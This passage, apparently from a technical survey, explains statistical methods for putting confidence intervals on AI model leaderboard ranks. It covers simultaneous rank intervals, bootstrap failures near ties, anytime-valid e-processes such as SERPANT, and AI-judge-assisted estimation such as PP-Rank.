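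*Simultaneous confidence intervals for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet, Solari and Goeman, 2021) instead tests every possible ordering of the items, including those with ties, at the 5% level. Only one ordering is true, so only one test can wrongly reject the truth, and no correction for the number of tests is needed. Each item's rank interval covers the ranks it has in the orderings that are not rejected.

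Four models can be ordered in 75 ways, allowing ties, and 45 models in more than 10⁶³, so the method is practical only with shortcuts that avoid testing every ordering. According to Chetverikov and colleagues, the ICRanks software, which implements these methods, also assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Bradley–Terry scores are not fully independent, because every battle affects two of them. The csranks package accepts any covariance matrix, so it is the easier choice for a leaderboard.

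### When many pairs have few battles or none

All of these methods assume that the estimated differences have nearly normal errors and that the analyst can estimate the size of those errors. Han and colleagues prove this for one pair chosen in advance, across a wide range of comparison graphs. Simultaneous intervals also need the approximation to work for all 990 pairs together, including those with the least data, and to be accurate about four standard errors from the centre, where normal approximations are less reliable than at two.

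In *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley–Terry–Luce Model* (2023), Gao, Shen and Zhang prove that the fitted scores have nearly normal errors even when few pairs have been compared, almost down to the point where the comparison graph becomes disconnected. They use this to build confidence intervals for individual ranks. Their result supports using standard errors on a leaderboard where most pairs have never been compared. But they assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared, whereas Arena's sampling rule deliberately favours some models.

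Spectral methods can also compute the scores, using a random walk that tends to move from each model to one that has beaten it. The walk spends more time at stronger models, and if the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the long-run share of time at each model is proportional to its strength, exp(s_i). The analyst finds these shares by solving a set of linear equations. Gao, Shen and Zhang show that the basic spectral estimate is less precise than the usual maximum-likelihood fit.

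Fan, Lou, Wang and Yu remove most of that disadvantage in their 2023 paper on spectral ranking. They compute the basic scores, then use them to choose better weights for a second round, which makes the result as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. Their theory also covers a fixed graph in which some sets of items have met only once. It does not require every pair to have the same chance of meeting, so it fits an uneven leaderboard more closely. To find c, they give the battles random weights and record the largest resulting error over all pairs. They then count resolved pairs in the usual way.

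Simultaneous intervals do not correct biased scores. If people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the sampling rule can change the order of the fitted scores, and the intervals will then assign high confidence to the wrong order. The analyst has to choose the weights for the pairs before building the intervals and use the matching sandwich covariance for V. The 95% coverage also applies only to a single analysis of a fixed set of votes, so a leaderboard that people check every day needs the anytime-valid methods discussed later.

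### Why resampling the ranks fails near ties

A simpler method is to bootstrap the votes, but the resulting 95% intervals can miss the true rank far more than 5% of the time when some of the true scores are equal or nearly equal. The analyst resamples the votes many times, records each model's rank in every resample, and takes the middle 95% of those ranks as the model's interval. The OECD has used a bootstrap procedure of this kind to report a "range of ranks" for countries in PISA, its international test of school students.

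Resampled scores vary around the estimated scores, so gaps between the estimates that arose by chance carry over into the resampled data as if they were real. Suppose 45 models are equally good, so each has a true rank of 1, but one is estimated to be 30th by chance. Its resampled scores vary around that low estimate, while those of the luckiest models vary around much higher ones. It will hardly ever come first, so its interval will leave out rank 1.

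Mogstad and colleagues analyze the coverage of a one-sided bootstrap interval that runs from some best rank down to last place. It contains rank 1 only if the model comes first in at least 5% of the resamples. With two equal models, this happens 95% of the time, which is the intended rate. With more than two, the model has to outscore whichever of the others did best by chance, and coverage is always below 95%. Their inequality implies that coverage is at most about 55% with 45 equal models and approaches zero as the number of models grows.

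This explains why resampled ranks had low coverage in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, averaging 0.661 compared with 0.984 for their own method. For some of the settings with a 95% target, the next table shows the average share of models whose interval contained every rank they could occupy.

| Models | Observations per model | Coverage, resampled ranks | Coverage, Holm's method |
|---|---|---|---|
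| 10 | 10 | 71% | 98% |
| 10 | 200 | 77% | 99% |
| 30 | 10 | 57% | 99% |
| 30 | 200 | 58% | 99% |

Using twenty times as much data barely improved coverage, because the accidental gaps and the resampling noise shrink at the same rate as data are added. Adding models made coverage worse. These figures are for marginal coverage, so the chance that all the resampled intervals in a table were correct at once must have been lower.

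Exact ties are probably rare among real AI models, but near-ties cause the same problem. Two models half a point apart behave like tied models until the standard error of their difference is well below half a point. By the rule of thumb, a standard error of half a point would take almost a million votes per model. No model in the late-2026 tables quoted earlier had more than about 84,000.

Mogstad and colleagues find c with a bootstrap of the score differences instead of the ranks. In each resample, the analyst subtracts the estimated gap between each pair of models from the resampled gap, then finds the largest error. The size of these errors hardly depends on whether the true scores are close, so ties don't cause problems. Bootstrapping the ranks directly is less reliable near ties, because ranks jump whenever two scores cross, and close scores cross often. A 2009 method by Xie and colleagues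 smooths out these jumps, but the analyst has to choose how much smoothing to apply.

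## Which statements about rank need simultaneous coverage

Simultaneous intervals limit the chance of any error across all statements about the order of the models, but most readers of a leaderboard want to make only one or two such statements. A narrower statement often needs a smaller gap between scores, and so fewer votes. Avelar Menendez and colleagues recommend marginal rank sets for questions about one model, such as whether it belongs in the top k, and simultaneous sets for decisions that depend on the order of several. This division is a sound starting point, but some common questions fit neither category.

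### What each statement costs

The table is for a leaderboard of 45 models with equal, independent errors and a 5% error rate. The last column uses the rule of thumb for standard errors to estimate how many votes each of two models needs before an estimated 10-point gap is large enough.

| Statement | Comparisons that could go wrong | Gap needed, in standard errors of the difference | Votes per model for a 10-point gap |
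|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B, both named in advance | 1 | 1.96 | 9,000 |
| The model in first place is the best | 1, with the runner-up | 1.96 | 9,000 |
| The best model is one of these | 44, in one direction | 3.05 | 22,000 |
| A, named in advance, ranks between these two places | 44 | 3.25 | 26,000 |
| The top ten are all among these | 350, in one direction | 3.63 | 32,000 |
| Every model ranks within its interval | 990 | 4.05 | 40,000 |

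All the thresholds except the one in the second row come from the Bonferroni correction. The number of votes needed is proportional to the square of the threshold. Covering one named model's rank takes about 2.8 times as many votes as comparing one named pair. Covering all 45 ranks takes only about 1.6 times as many votes as covering one model's rank, or (4.05/3.25)². All the thresholds assume that the analyst looks once at a fixed set of votes.

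### The top two, picked after looking

If the data treat all the models symmetrically, the second row holds even though the votes determine which two models come first and second. Hung and Fithian (2016) prove in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* that, under this condition, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough to show that the winner is truly the best.

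Their example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which 276 supported Donald Trump and 214 supported Ted Cruz. If the two were really tied, each of these 490 respondents would be equally likely to choose either, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.006. This is enough evidence that Trump led all the candidates, even though nobody had chosen Cruz as the rival to test before the poll.

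Testing whether the candidate that came first is truly the best requires no correction for the number of candidates, because only one can come first. A false result requires a candidate other than the true best to come first and then pass the test. If each such candidate passes at most 5% of the times it comes first, the total error rate is also at most 5%, because their chances of coming first add up to no more than one. The test must be two-sided, because with two equal candidates, whichever came first would pass a one-sided 5% test 10% of the time.

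The same test can continue down the list, comparing second with third, then third with fourth, until a comparison fails. The chance of any error in the verified places is still at most 5%. In the Iowa poll, this verifies the first four places and stops at the fifth, where two candidates had 36 supporters each. On a crowded leaderboard, the procedure would usually stop early, and it gives no information about the places below where it stops.

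For Bradley–Terry data, Hung and Fithian's proof covers a round robin, in which all pairs meet equally often. The test can fail badly when vote counts are unequal. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five estimates, where the candidate with the highest true mean also has by far the least precise estimate. When that estimate is low by chance, two precisely measured candidates can take the top places with a clear gap between them. In one such case, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a false winner. Its overall error rate in the example is at least 34.4%. On Arena, a strong new model with few votes could be ranked too low in the same way.

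Their replacement compares the winner with every other model. If the winner has score x_1 and standard error σ_1, the p-value against model j is

p_j = [1 − Φ((x_1 − m_j)/v_j)] / [1 − Φ((h_j − m_j)/v_j)]

m_j = (σ_j² x_1 + σ_1² x_j) / (σ_1² + σ_j²)

v_j = σ_1² / √(σ_1² + σ_j²)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and h_j is the larger of m_j and the highest score among the remaining models. The numerator is the ordinary one-sided p-value for the winner against j. The denominator accounts for the winner having come first. It is at most one half, so p_j is at least as large as the two-sided p-value. The winner is verified only if the largest p_j is below 5%.

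In the earlier four-model example, A had 1500 points and B 1492.5, each with a standard error of 2, while C had 1490 with a standard error of 8. The p-value is 0.008 for A against B but 0.225 for A against C, so A is not verified as the best. More votes on C would help most. The method assumes independent errors, so it is only approximate for Bradley–Terry scores, whose errors are correlated. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the correlated case open.

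### Which models could be the best

When no winner stands out, an analyst can still list the models that might be best. The list should contain the true best model with 95% probability, so the analyst drops a model only if some other model is significantly better.

This list requires a correction for 44 comparisons, even though only one model can be the best (leaving ties aside). *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (de Heide, 2026) explains why. Exactly one of the 45 hypotheses "model i is the best" is true, and the only possible error is to reject it, so no correction across the 45 hypotheses is needed. But if the analyst tests each hypothesis by comparing model i with its rivals one at a time, the true best model has 44 chances of being wrongly eliminated, so the correction is needed within that model's test. de Heide adds that a joint test of all 44 comparisons could do better than Bonferroni.

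The statistician Jason Hsu developed such a method, called multiple comparisons with the best. His 1984 intervals estimate how far each model is above or below the best of the others. With equal errors, write g_i for model i's estimated score minus the highest estimate among its rivals. The interval for the true difference runs

from min(0, g_i − c·se) to max(0, g_i + c·se)

For 45 models with independent errors, c is about 2.85. Bonferroni gives a larger value, 3.05, because it does not account for the error that the 44 comparisons share through their common model. If each model has 10,000 votes, c·se is about 14 points. If the leader has 1500 points, the second model 1495 and the tenth 1480, their intervals are −9 to 19, −19 to 9 and −34 to 0.

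*Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) explains how to read Hsu's intervals, which it applies to groups in an experiment. An upper limit of zero rules a group out as the best, and a lower limit of zero identifies it as one of the best. A lower limit just below zero means the group is at least close to the best. In the example, the intervals rule out the tenth model and leave the first two as candidates. The second could be as much as 19 points behind the best model, which corresponds to winning about 47% of battles against it.

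### The zoom correction

Hopeless candidates still count towards the correction in these methods. If 40 of the 45 models are far behind, there is little danger that one of them will come first by luck, yet the threshold allows for all of them. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, remove most of this cost with what they call the zoom correction:

1. Take any possible set of true scores, and let Δ_j be model j's distance behind the best model in that set.
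2. Check whether each estimate is within r or Δ_j/2 of its supposed true score, whichever is larger. Make r as small as possible while keeping the chance of rejecting the correct set at 5% or less.
3. Keep all the sets that pass. A model is a candidate for the best if it comes first in at least one of them.

Models far behind get wide limits, which they almost never exceed, so nearly all of the 5% error allowance is available for the leaders. The candidates are all the models within 2r of the highest estimate, where r is calculated for the least favourable set of true scores consistent with the data.

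Suppose that all 45 models have 10,000 votes, five are close together at the top and the other 40 are at least 70 points behind. With a full correction, r is 3.26 standard errors and every model within 23 points of the leader stays on the list. With the zoom correction, r falls to 2.58 standard errors and the cut-off to 18 points. Hsu's cut-off for the same votes is 14 points, but it requires knowing how the errors depend on one another, while the zoom correction works under any dependence.

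Zrnic and Fithian compared the full and zoom corrections on Chatbot Arena data from 2024, when a version of ChatGPT-4o was in the lead. At a 90% confidence level, the full correction left two models that could be the best by Bradley–Terry score, while the zoom correction left only ChatGPT-4o. By raw win rate, the full correction left nine models and the zoom correction left six. Both win-rate lists included an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, presumably because it had faced weak opponents in 2023.

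Another way to ignore weak candidates is to use half the data to eliminate them and the other half to analyse the survivors. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) describes this for estimating the best model's performance, and notes that splitting the data widens intervals by a factor of √2. With 45 models and Bonferroni corrections, splitting gives narrower intervals than analysing every model with all the data only if no more than two models survive the first half.

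### Who is in the top ten

A question about the top ten can mean several things, and the cost depends on which one the reader has in mind.

Simultaneous rank intervals can produce a list that contains all of the true top ten. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) uses only the better end of each interval and keeps a model on the list if that rank is ten or better. This method controls all 1,980 one-sided claims among 45 models, so it needs the full threshold of 4.05. A lower threshold is enough if no models tie at the boundary. A true top-ten model drops off the list only if at least ten others are ranked above it. At most nine of those can belong to the true top ten, so at least one must be an outside model wrongly ranked above it. There are 10 × 35 = 350 pairs of a top-ten model and an outside model, which gives the threshold of 3.63 in the table.

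A developer who asks whether its own model is in the top ten needs even less. To claim that it is, the developer must find the model better than at least 35 of its 44 rivals, leaving at most nine that might be better. If the model really ranks 11th or lower, at least ten rivals are better, so at least one of those ten must have been counted among the 35 by mistake. Allowing a 0.5% chance of error for each of the ten gives a one-sided threshold of 2.58, however many models the leaderboard has. For the claim that a model named in advance is the best, the same argument gives a threshold of 1.645, but the model has to exceed it against all 44 rivals.

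To confirm that the ten models currently shown at the top are the true top ten, Goldwasser and colleagues test each of the ten against every model below them, using their corrected p-values, and accept the set only if all the tests pass. They make no further correction for the number of tests, but a single close pair at the boundary is enough to prevent confirmation.

### Differences too small to matter

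A reader who must choose one model has good reason to find simultaneous coverage excessive. A 7-point lead means winning 51% of battles, so a reader who mistakenly picks the second-best model, 7 points behind the best, gets answers that people prefer almost as often. The reader also has to pick something, and insisting on a 20-point gap would only delay the choice. Without other information, the model with the highest score is a sensible choice whether or not its lead is significant.

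Significance can also be too easy to reach. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. These data are benchmark accuracies, not votes. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, every model's rank interval shrank to a single place, although some of the models in the middle had nearly the same accuracy. (They warn that this analysis understates the uncertainty, because answers within a subject or to the same question are related.)

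They therefore add an indifference margin, δ, and count model j as better than model k only if the data reject

μ_j − μ_k ≤ δ

where μ is the true accuracy. With a margin of two percentage points, the rank intervals overlapped again. The analyst should set the margin in advance, from knowledge of what matters in practice, or choose it using separate data.

The same idea would work for Arena scores. With all pairs compared and 10,000 votes per model, a margin of 7 points would raise the required gap from 20 points to 27. With a million votes per model, it would raise the gap from 2 points to about 9. The margin makes rank intervals wider and changes their meaning, because they now count only models that are better by more than 7 points. It also doesn't divide the leaderboard into separate groups. If A is 5 points ahead of B and B is 5 points ahead of C, both of those pairs are practically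 equal, but A and C are not, because they are 10 points apart.

Someone choosing a model may find the lower limits of Hsu's intervals more useful than any rank. These limits show how much worse than the best a model could be, and the reader can weigh that difference against the model's price.

### Tolerating some false orderings

Under family-wise control, one false ordering among 990 counts as a failure of the whole table. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most 0.05 · i/990, and accepts the first i results. If 700 pairs pass, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.035, or about 2.10 standard errors, compared with 4.05 for all pairs under Bonferroni. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest false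 discovery rate methods as less conservative ways to identify members of the top k.

For someone who wants a broad picture of the field, a 5% share of false orderings may be acceptable. But correct orderings of easily separated models can keep the overall share low even when many orderings of close models are false. Suppose 18 of the 45 models are equally good. At a cut-off of 0.035, the 153 pairs among them would produce about five false orderings, less than 1% of the 700 announced. Yet every ordering announced within that group would be false, and those may be the pairs readers care about.

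A Bayesian analysis avoids the choice of error rate by reporting probabilities directly. The analyst combines the votes with a prior distribution for the scores, draws many sets of scores from the resulting posterior distribution, and counts how often each model comes first or finishes in the top ten. If two models have 10,000 votes each and one scores 5 points higher, a flat prior gives about an 85% probability that the higher-scoring model is better. A buyer can use that probability even though the difference is far from statistically significant.

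The prior matters more in a large table. With a flat prior, the plausible scores spread around the estimates much as bootstrap resamples do, so the rank probabilities have the same weakness near ties. A prior that pulls similar scores together reduces this problem, and the analyst can use the leaderboard itself to estimate how strong the pull should be. Hung and Fithian cite a 1989 empirical Bayes method of this kind for selecting the best of several populations. Different priors can give different probabilities from the same votes, so a leaderboard would have to publish its prior too.

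### Comparisons chosen after seeing the order

The main argument for simultaneous intervals is that leaderboard readers rarely choose a comparison in advance. They look at the table, notice a large gap or a surprising position, and then ask whether it is real. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that marginal intervals can fall below their stated coverage after this kind of selection, while simultaneous intervals remain valid whichever models the reader picks.

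Suppose 45 models are equally good, with equal and independent errors. An ordinary test of two models chosen in advance finds a false difference 5% of the time. If the reader uses the same test to compare the top-ranked model with the bottom-ranked one, that rises to more than 99%. Marginal rank intervals, with their threshold of 3.25, would still put the top model above the bottom one about 36% of the time. Simultaneous intervals keep this at 5% or less.

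Avelar Menendez and colleagues report 95% marginal intervals for the ranks of ten models on ten kinds of prompt, 100 intervals in all. They single out Grok-4, whose interval for prompts tagged "Specificity" contains only first place, and describe this as statistically supported dominance. But none of the other 99 intervals contains only first place, and with 95% marginal coverage, up to five of the 100 could be expected to miss the true rank. The result may well be right, but only someone who had chosen to ask about Grok-4 and these prompts before searching the tables could rely on the stated 95%.

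Some readers don't need the threshold for all pairs. A buyer who chooses two models to compare before seeing the results can use 1.96, and a reader interested only in the best model can use a confidence set for the best, which accounts for the leader being chosen from the data. But Arena publishes one set of intervals for readers whose questions it cannot know. Those intervals need simultaneous coverage if readers are to compare any models they like.

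## Sampling that adapts and leaderboards that are read every day

The thresholds so far hold for a single analysis of a fixed set of votes that the platform collected without regard to earlier results. Arena meets neither condition, because anyone can check the leaderboard on any day, and the platform gives leading models more battles, so past votes influence which models it pairs next.

Adaptive sampling can distort an average, as a small example shows. Two equally good models, A and B, meet in one battle, and the platform gives them a second only if A wins the first. Half the time A loses the first battle, and its win rate stays at 0%. A quarter of the time it wins both battles, and a quarter of the time it wins one of two. Its expected win rate is therefore 37.5%, although its true win rate is 50%. The bias arises because a second battle can lower A's win rate after a win, but A never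 gets the chance to raise it after a loss. With thousands of votes per model this bias is much smaller, but the usual formulas do not correct for it.

### How often repeated looks go wrong

Each time an analyst tests a growing set of votes, there is another chance that luck will produce a significant difference. If two models are equal and the analyst applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false result is about 19%, as Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. If the analyst keeps testing indefinitely as votes arrive, a false result is eventually certain.

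In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured the effect on rank intervals. They simulated six models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranks 200 times along the way. The standard intervals used Holm's correction over all 30 ordered pairs, with either an exact test or a normal approximation. The table shows how often at least one rank statement was false at any of the 200 checks, when the stated error rate was 5%.

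| True accuracies | Standard intervals, exact test | Standard intervals, normal approximation | Khosravi and Huo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Ties at ranks 1 and 3 | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No ties, gaps of 0.4 percentage points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

With all six models equal and a single planned look, the two standard versions were wrong only 3.3% and 3.6% of the time, so the repeated looks caused the excess errors. Khosravi and Huo's own method stays valid under repeated looks, but it applies to models scored on the same questions, and they explicitly exclude battles. Repeated looks cause the same problem with battles, though the percentages would differ.

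The intervals' stated error rate holds for someone who checks the leaderboard once, on a date chosen in advance. It no longer applies when a developer checks every morning and issues a press release on the first day its model has a rank interval of 1–1, or when a platform keeps sending votes to a close pair until it can tell which model ranks higher.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of ever making a false statement, however often people check the results and whatever makes them stop. Many of these methods test a claim such as "i is no better than j" with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on i in every battle between the two. Before each vote, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money. A vote for i multiplies the money by 1 + λ, a vote for j multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

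If i is no better than j, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α or after a last battle fixed in advance, whichever comes first, and let q be the chance of reaching 1/α by then. Wealth cannot be negative, so the expected final wealth is at least q · (1/α). It is also at most 1, so q is at most α. This is true however late the last battle is, so the bound holds for all time. At α = 5%, a gambler who backs a model that is no better than its opponent has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one unit into 20. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939, and statisticians call a running wealth of this kind an e-process.

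An analyst can therefore check the wealth after every vote and reject the claim as soon as it reaches 20. This remains valid under adaptive sampling if the choice of pair depends only on earlier votes, because skipping rounds of a fair game can't raise a gambler's expected wealth. In the two-battle example, a gambler who stakes half the current wealth on each battle ends with 0.5 with probability 1/2, 2.25 with probability 1/4 and 0.75 with probability 1/4. The average final wealth is exactly 1, even though the average win rate was badly biased.

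The size of the stake affects how fast evidence accumulates. If i wins 60% of its battles and there are no ties, the best stake is 20% of current wealth. The wealth then typically grows by about 2% per battle and reaches 20 after about 150 battles. A gambler who stakes 50% each time will lose nearly everything in the long run, even though i is better.

The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, so Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. This average is never less than a fifth of the best gambler's wealth. But if the gap is small enough, even the 3% gambler loses in the long run. Without ties, this would happen when the models are less than about five Arena points apart, and the test might never establish which is better. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi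 and colleagues, 2026) instead sets each stake from the win rate observed so far.

### SERPANT: e-processes for battles

In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used these tests to build a method for ranking models from battles. The method, SERPANT (Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing), runs an e-process for each pair of models and controls the family-wise error rate at every point during data collection.

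According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT uses a Bonferroni correction. With M models there are M(M − 1) claims of the form "i is no better than j", and each gets an error allowance of α/(M(M − 1)). For 45 models, a gambler needs a wealth of 39,600 instead of 20 to settle a claim. Because wealth grows exponentially when the gambler backs the better model with a suitable stake, this takes only about 530 battles instead of 150 in the 60% example.

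If the tests put A above B and B above C, SERPANT also puts A above C. This adds no error if people's preferences are consistent, but in a cycle like the one in the earlier example, the inferred order of A and C is false.

SERPANT also selects which models to compare next. A resolved pair needs no more votes, so a tournament-style rule assigns later battles to the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. Voting can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and a top-k version stops once it has identified the top k models. If data collection ends early, the result is a partial order that leaves some pairs unresolved.

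The main drawback is that a pairwise e-process uses only the battles between its own two models, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit also uses their battles against other opponents. Arena has about 100 votes per pair on average. With 427 models and a Bonferroni correction, one model would have to win about 77% of 100 battles to be ranked above the other, a gap of more than 200 points. Simultaneous intervals from a Bradley–Terry fit need a gap of about 25 points if each model has 10,000 votes. SERPANT is therefore better suited to a platform where it can choose which pairs get votes than to an existing table with votes scattered over 90,951 pairs.

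Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a similar test inside a sorting algorithm, which requests only the comparisons it needs to produce a complete ranking. In their experiments, the rankings were accurate with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget. They also choose the prompts, using an AI model to predict which ones will bring out a clear preference. To correct for this selection, the method multiplies the wealth after each vote by p/q, where p is the prompt's share in the target population and q is the probability with which the method picked it. Bad predictions increase the number of votes needed but do not invalidate the test, because only the human votes count as evidence.

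The gain from choosing prompts depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and people prefer the better model 90% of the time on one and 60% of the time on the other. Ideal prompt selection would cut the votes needed at α = 5% from about 23 to 21, according to Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' formula. Arena's users write their own prompts, so Arena could apply this idea only by choosing which pair of models to use for each incoming prompt.

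These tests also assume that each battle is independent of the earlier ones. That is doubtful within a single chat, where a user who likes long answers will probably like them again in the next round. A gambler who saw the first vote could then profit from the second even if the models are equally good overall. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulations of benchmark scores that dependence within dialogues can lead to false differences when a method treats every item as independent. Its solution is to average the scores within each dialogue and bet on the average. Arena's analysts could likewise treat all the votes for a pair of models in one chat as a single result.

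### Testing whole orderings and narrower questions

Khosravi and Huo's method for shared questions tests every possible ordering of the models, like the partitioning method described earlier, but uses gamblers' wealth as evidence against each one. If an ordering is true, the gamblers who bet against it should not gain much wealth, so the method averages their wealth and discards the ordering when the average reaches 1/α. It then reports what all the remaining orderings have in common. With more than about eight models, it needs a shortcut or an integer-programming solver.

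They tested the method on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a former ranking of open models by benchmark scores. Halfway through the MMLU questions, it had established 50% of the true orderings among the 20 highest-scoring models. At the same point on ARC-Challenge, another benchmark, it had established none. Finding out whether each of 395 models was in the top three was easier. It took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation because the method could stop testing most models early.

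Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, reduced the number of questions further by testing only the statement of interest. With 15 models from the same leaderboard, their method needed 41–47% fewer questions than Khosravi and Huo's to identify the top five. They also prove that the expected number of questions needed to decide whether one named model is in the top k stays bounded if that model is clearly above or below the cut-off, even when two other models are almost tied there. The number needed to identify the whole top k grows without limit as those two approach a tie.

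### PP-Rank: adaptive votes plus AI judges

Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, keeps the Bradley–Terry scores and uses inverse-probability weights to correct for adaptive sampling. To gain precision, it adds predictions from an AI judge, a model that estimates which of two answers a person would prefer. These predictions are easy enough to collect for many prompts on which nobody has voted.

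AI judges can be biased, and PP-Rank uses the human votes to remove the bias. For the win rate of one pair, the estimate is

λ · (average prediction on prompts without votes) + average of (vote − λ · prediction) on prompts with votes

The second average uses the weights for adaptive sampling. Suppose people prefer model A on 60% of prompts, but the judge prefers it on 70%. With λ = 1, the first term is 70% and the second averages −10%, which gives 60%. With λ = 0.5, the terms average 35% and 25%, which also add up to 60%. The judge's bias cancels for any λ, so λ affects only the precision.

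The gain in precision comes from the second term. If the judge's predictions track the votes, the differences between predictions and votes vary less than the votes themselves. The first term adds little noise when it covers many prompts. If the correlation between predictions and votes is 0.6, λ is set to its best value, and there is no limit on the number of prompts without votes, the variance falls by 36%, as much as it would with 56% more votes.

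PP-Rank applies the same correction to the equations that determine the Bradley–Terry scores. It can use a separate λ for each pair, chosen from the data to minimise the sum of the variances of the fitted scores. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the method uses only the human votes, so in large samples that sum is never larger than it would be without the judge. PP-Rank then builds simultaneous intervals for all score differences and counts resolved pairs to get the rank intervals.

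The theory assumes that prompts and preferences come from a fixed population, and that neither model in any pair would win every battle. It also places three conditions on the sampling rule:

- The platform chooses the pair before the vote, using only the prompt and earlier data.
- The probability of choosing each pair, given the prompt, settles down over time.
- Every pair always keeps at least some fixed minimum probability.

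Sargent and colleagues prove that the last condition is hard to avoid. If votes on a pair are noisy and its sampling probability falls to zero, no regular estimator of its win rate can have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the total number of votes on the platform. A regular estimator is one that behaves stably when the true preferences change slightly. For example, a pair sampled with probability 1/√t at vote t will have had about 2,000 battles after a million votes and about 4,000 after four million. Quadrupling the total number of votes therefore reduces the error in its win rate by a factor of only √2, whereas it would halve the error if the sampling probability were fixed.

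An AI judge would remove this limit only if it reproduced each vote exactly. A correct forecast that 60% of people will prefer A is not enough, because the next person could still vote either way.

Arena fails the condition for any two models that were never on the site together. Even if a platform never retires a model, the minimum can be tiny. If a platform with 427 models gives 10% of its battles to randomly chosen pairs, each pair is guaranteed only about one battle in 910,000. At that rate, a pair could get as few as about ten of Arena's 9.2 million votes on average, each with a very large weight. A few such votes could shift the scores noticeably, and the normal approximation behind the intervals would be poor.

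### What PP-Rank gained in experiments

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models, using prompts and answers from a public dataset. The judge was an average of ten AI judges. The simulated human votes came from a separate AI model that scores answers. After an initial phase, the sampling rule assigned 90% of its battles to the five models with the highest current scores. Each trial had 10,000 battles with votes and 30,000 prompts without votes. The table shows score intervals converted to Arena points.

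| Result over 1,000 trials | Weighted votes only | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of a score interval | 59 points | 48 points |
| Average width of a rank interval | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Trials that resolved Mixtral above Ministral | 50.5% | 66.2% |
| Trials with the complete ranking correct | 28.6% | 35.7% |

Squared error fell by as much as it would have with about 56% more votes. The rank intervals narrowed by only 10%, because an interval narrows only when the order of another pair of models is established. For ten moderately difficult statements about whether a model was among the best or worst few, the average success rate rose from 53% to 69%.

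Choosing battles to suit the question also helped. When the aim was to certify the best model and rule out the other nine, uniform sampling succeeded in 38% of trials. A rule that more often sampled models that might or might not be the best raised the success rate to 52%, and adding the AI judge raised it to 74%.

The next table shows why the weights matter. For intervals with a stated coverage of 90%, it gives the lowest actual coverage across all 45 score differences.

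| Sampling rule | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes | PP-Rank | AI judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the current top five | 40% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| More battles for close pairs | 50% | 87% | 88% | 0% |
| The rule in the platform's founding paper | 88% | 88% | 87% | 0% |
| Triple weight for the top 30% of models | 72% | 88% | 88% | 0% |

The last rule is a variant of one that LMArena described in 2025. When the votes were not weighted, the rule in the founding paper did little harm because it spread the battles almost evenly. Under every rule, intervals from the AI judge alone missed at least one of the 45 true differences in every trial.

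The gains could be smaller with human voters. The simulated voter is an AI model that always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, and other AI models may predict its votes more easily than a person's. The coverage results depend less on how predictable the voter is, because the correction works even with a poor judge.

A good judge also lets a platform randomly sample expensive models less often. In another simulation with four models, priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank cut costs by 53% with a judge that predicted preferences perfectly and by 14% with a mediocre one, without losing precision.

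### The price in extra votes

PP-Rank's guarantee applies to one analysis at a time fixed in advance, so it does not hold for a leaderboard that is read every day. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, by Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, allows for both adaptive sampling and continuous monitoring in algorithms that choose an action for each user and learn from the outcome. A platform that chooses a pair of models for each prompt is similar.

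The next table estimates the penalty for unlimited looks when voters choose directly between two close models, with no ties. It compares Bonferroni thresholds for one planned look with the equivalent thresholds for an e-process whose gambler happens to use the best stake.

| Statements covered | Threshold for one planned look | Threshold for unlimited looks | Extra battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
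| One pair | 1.96 | 2.72 | 92% |
| All pairs of 45 models | 4.05 | 4.60 | 29% |
| All pairs of 427 models | 5.01 | 5.50 | 20% |

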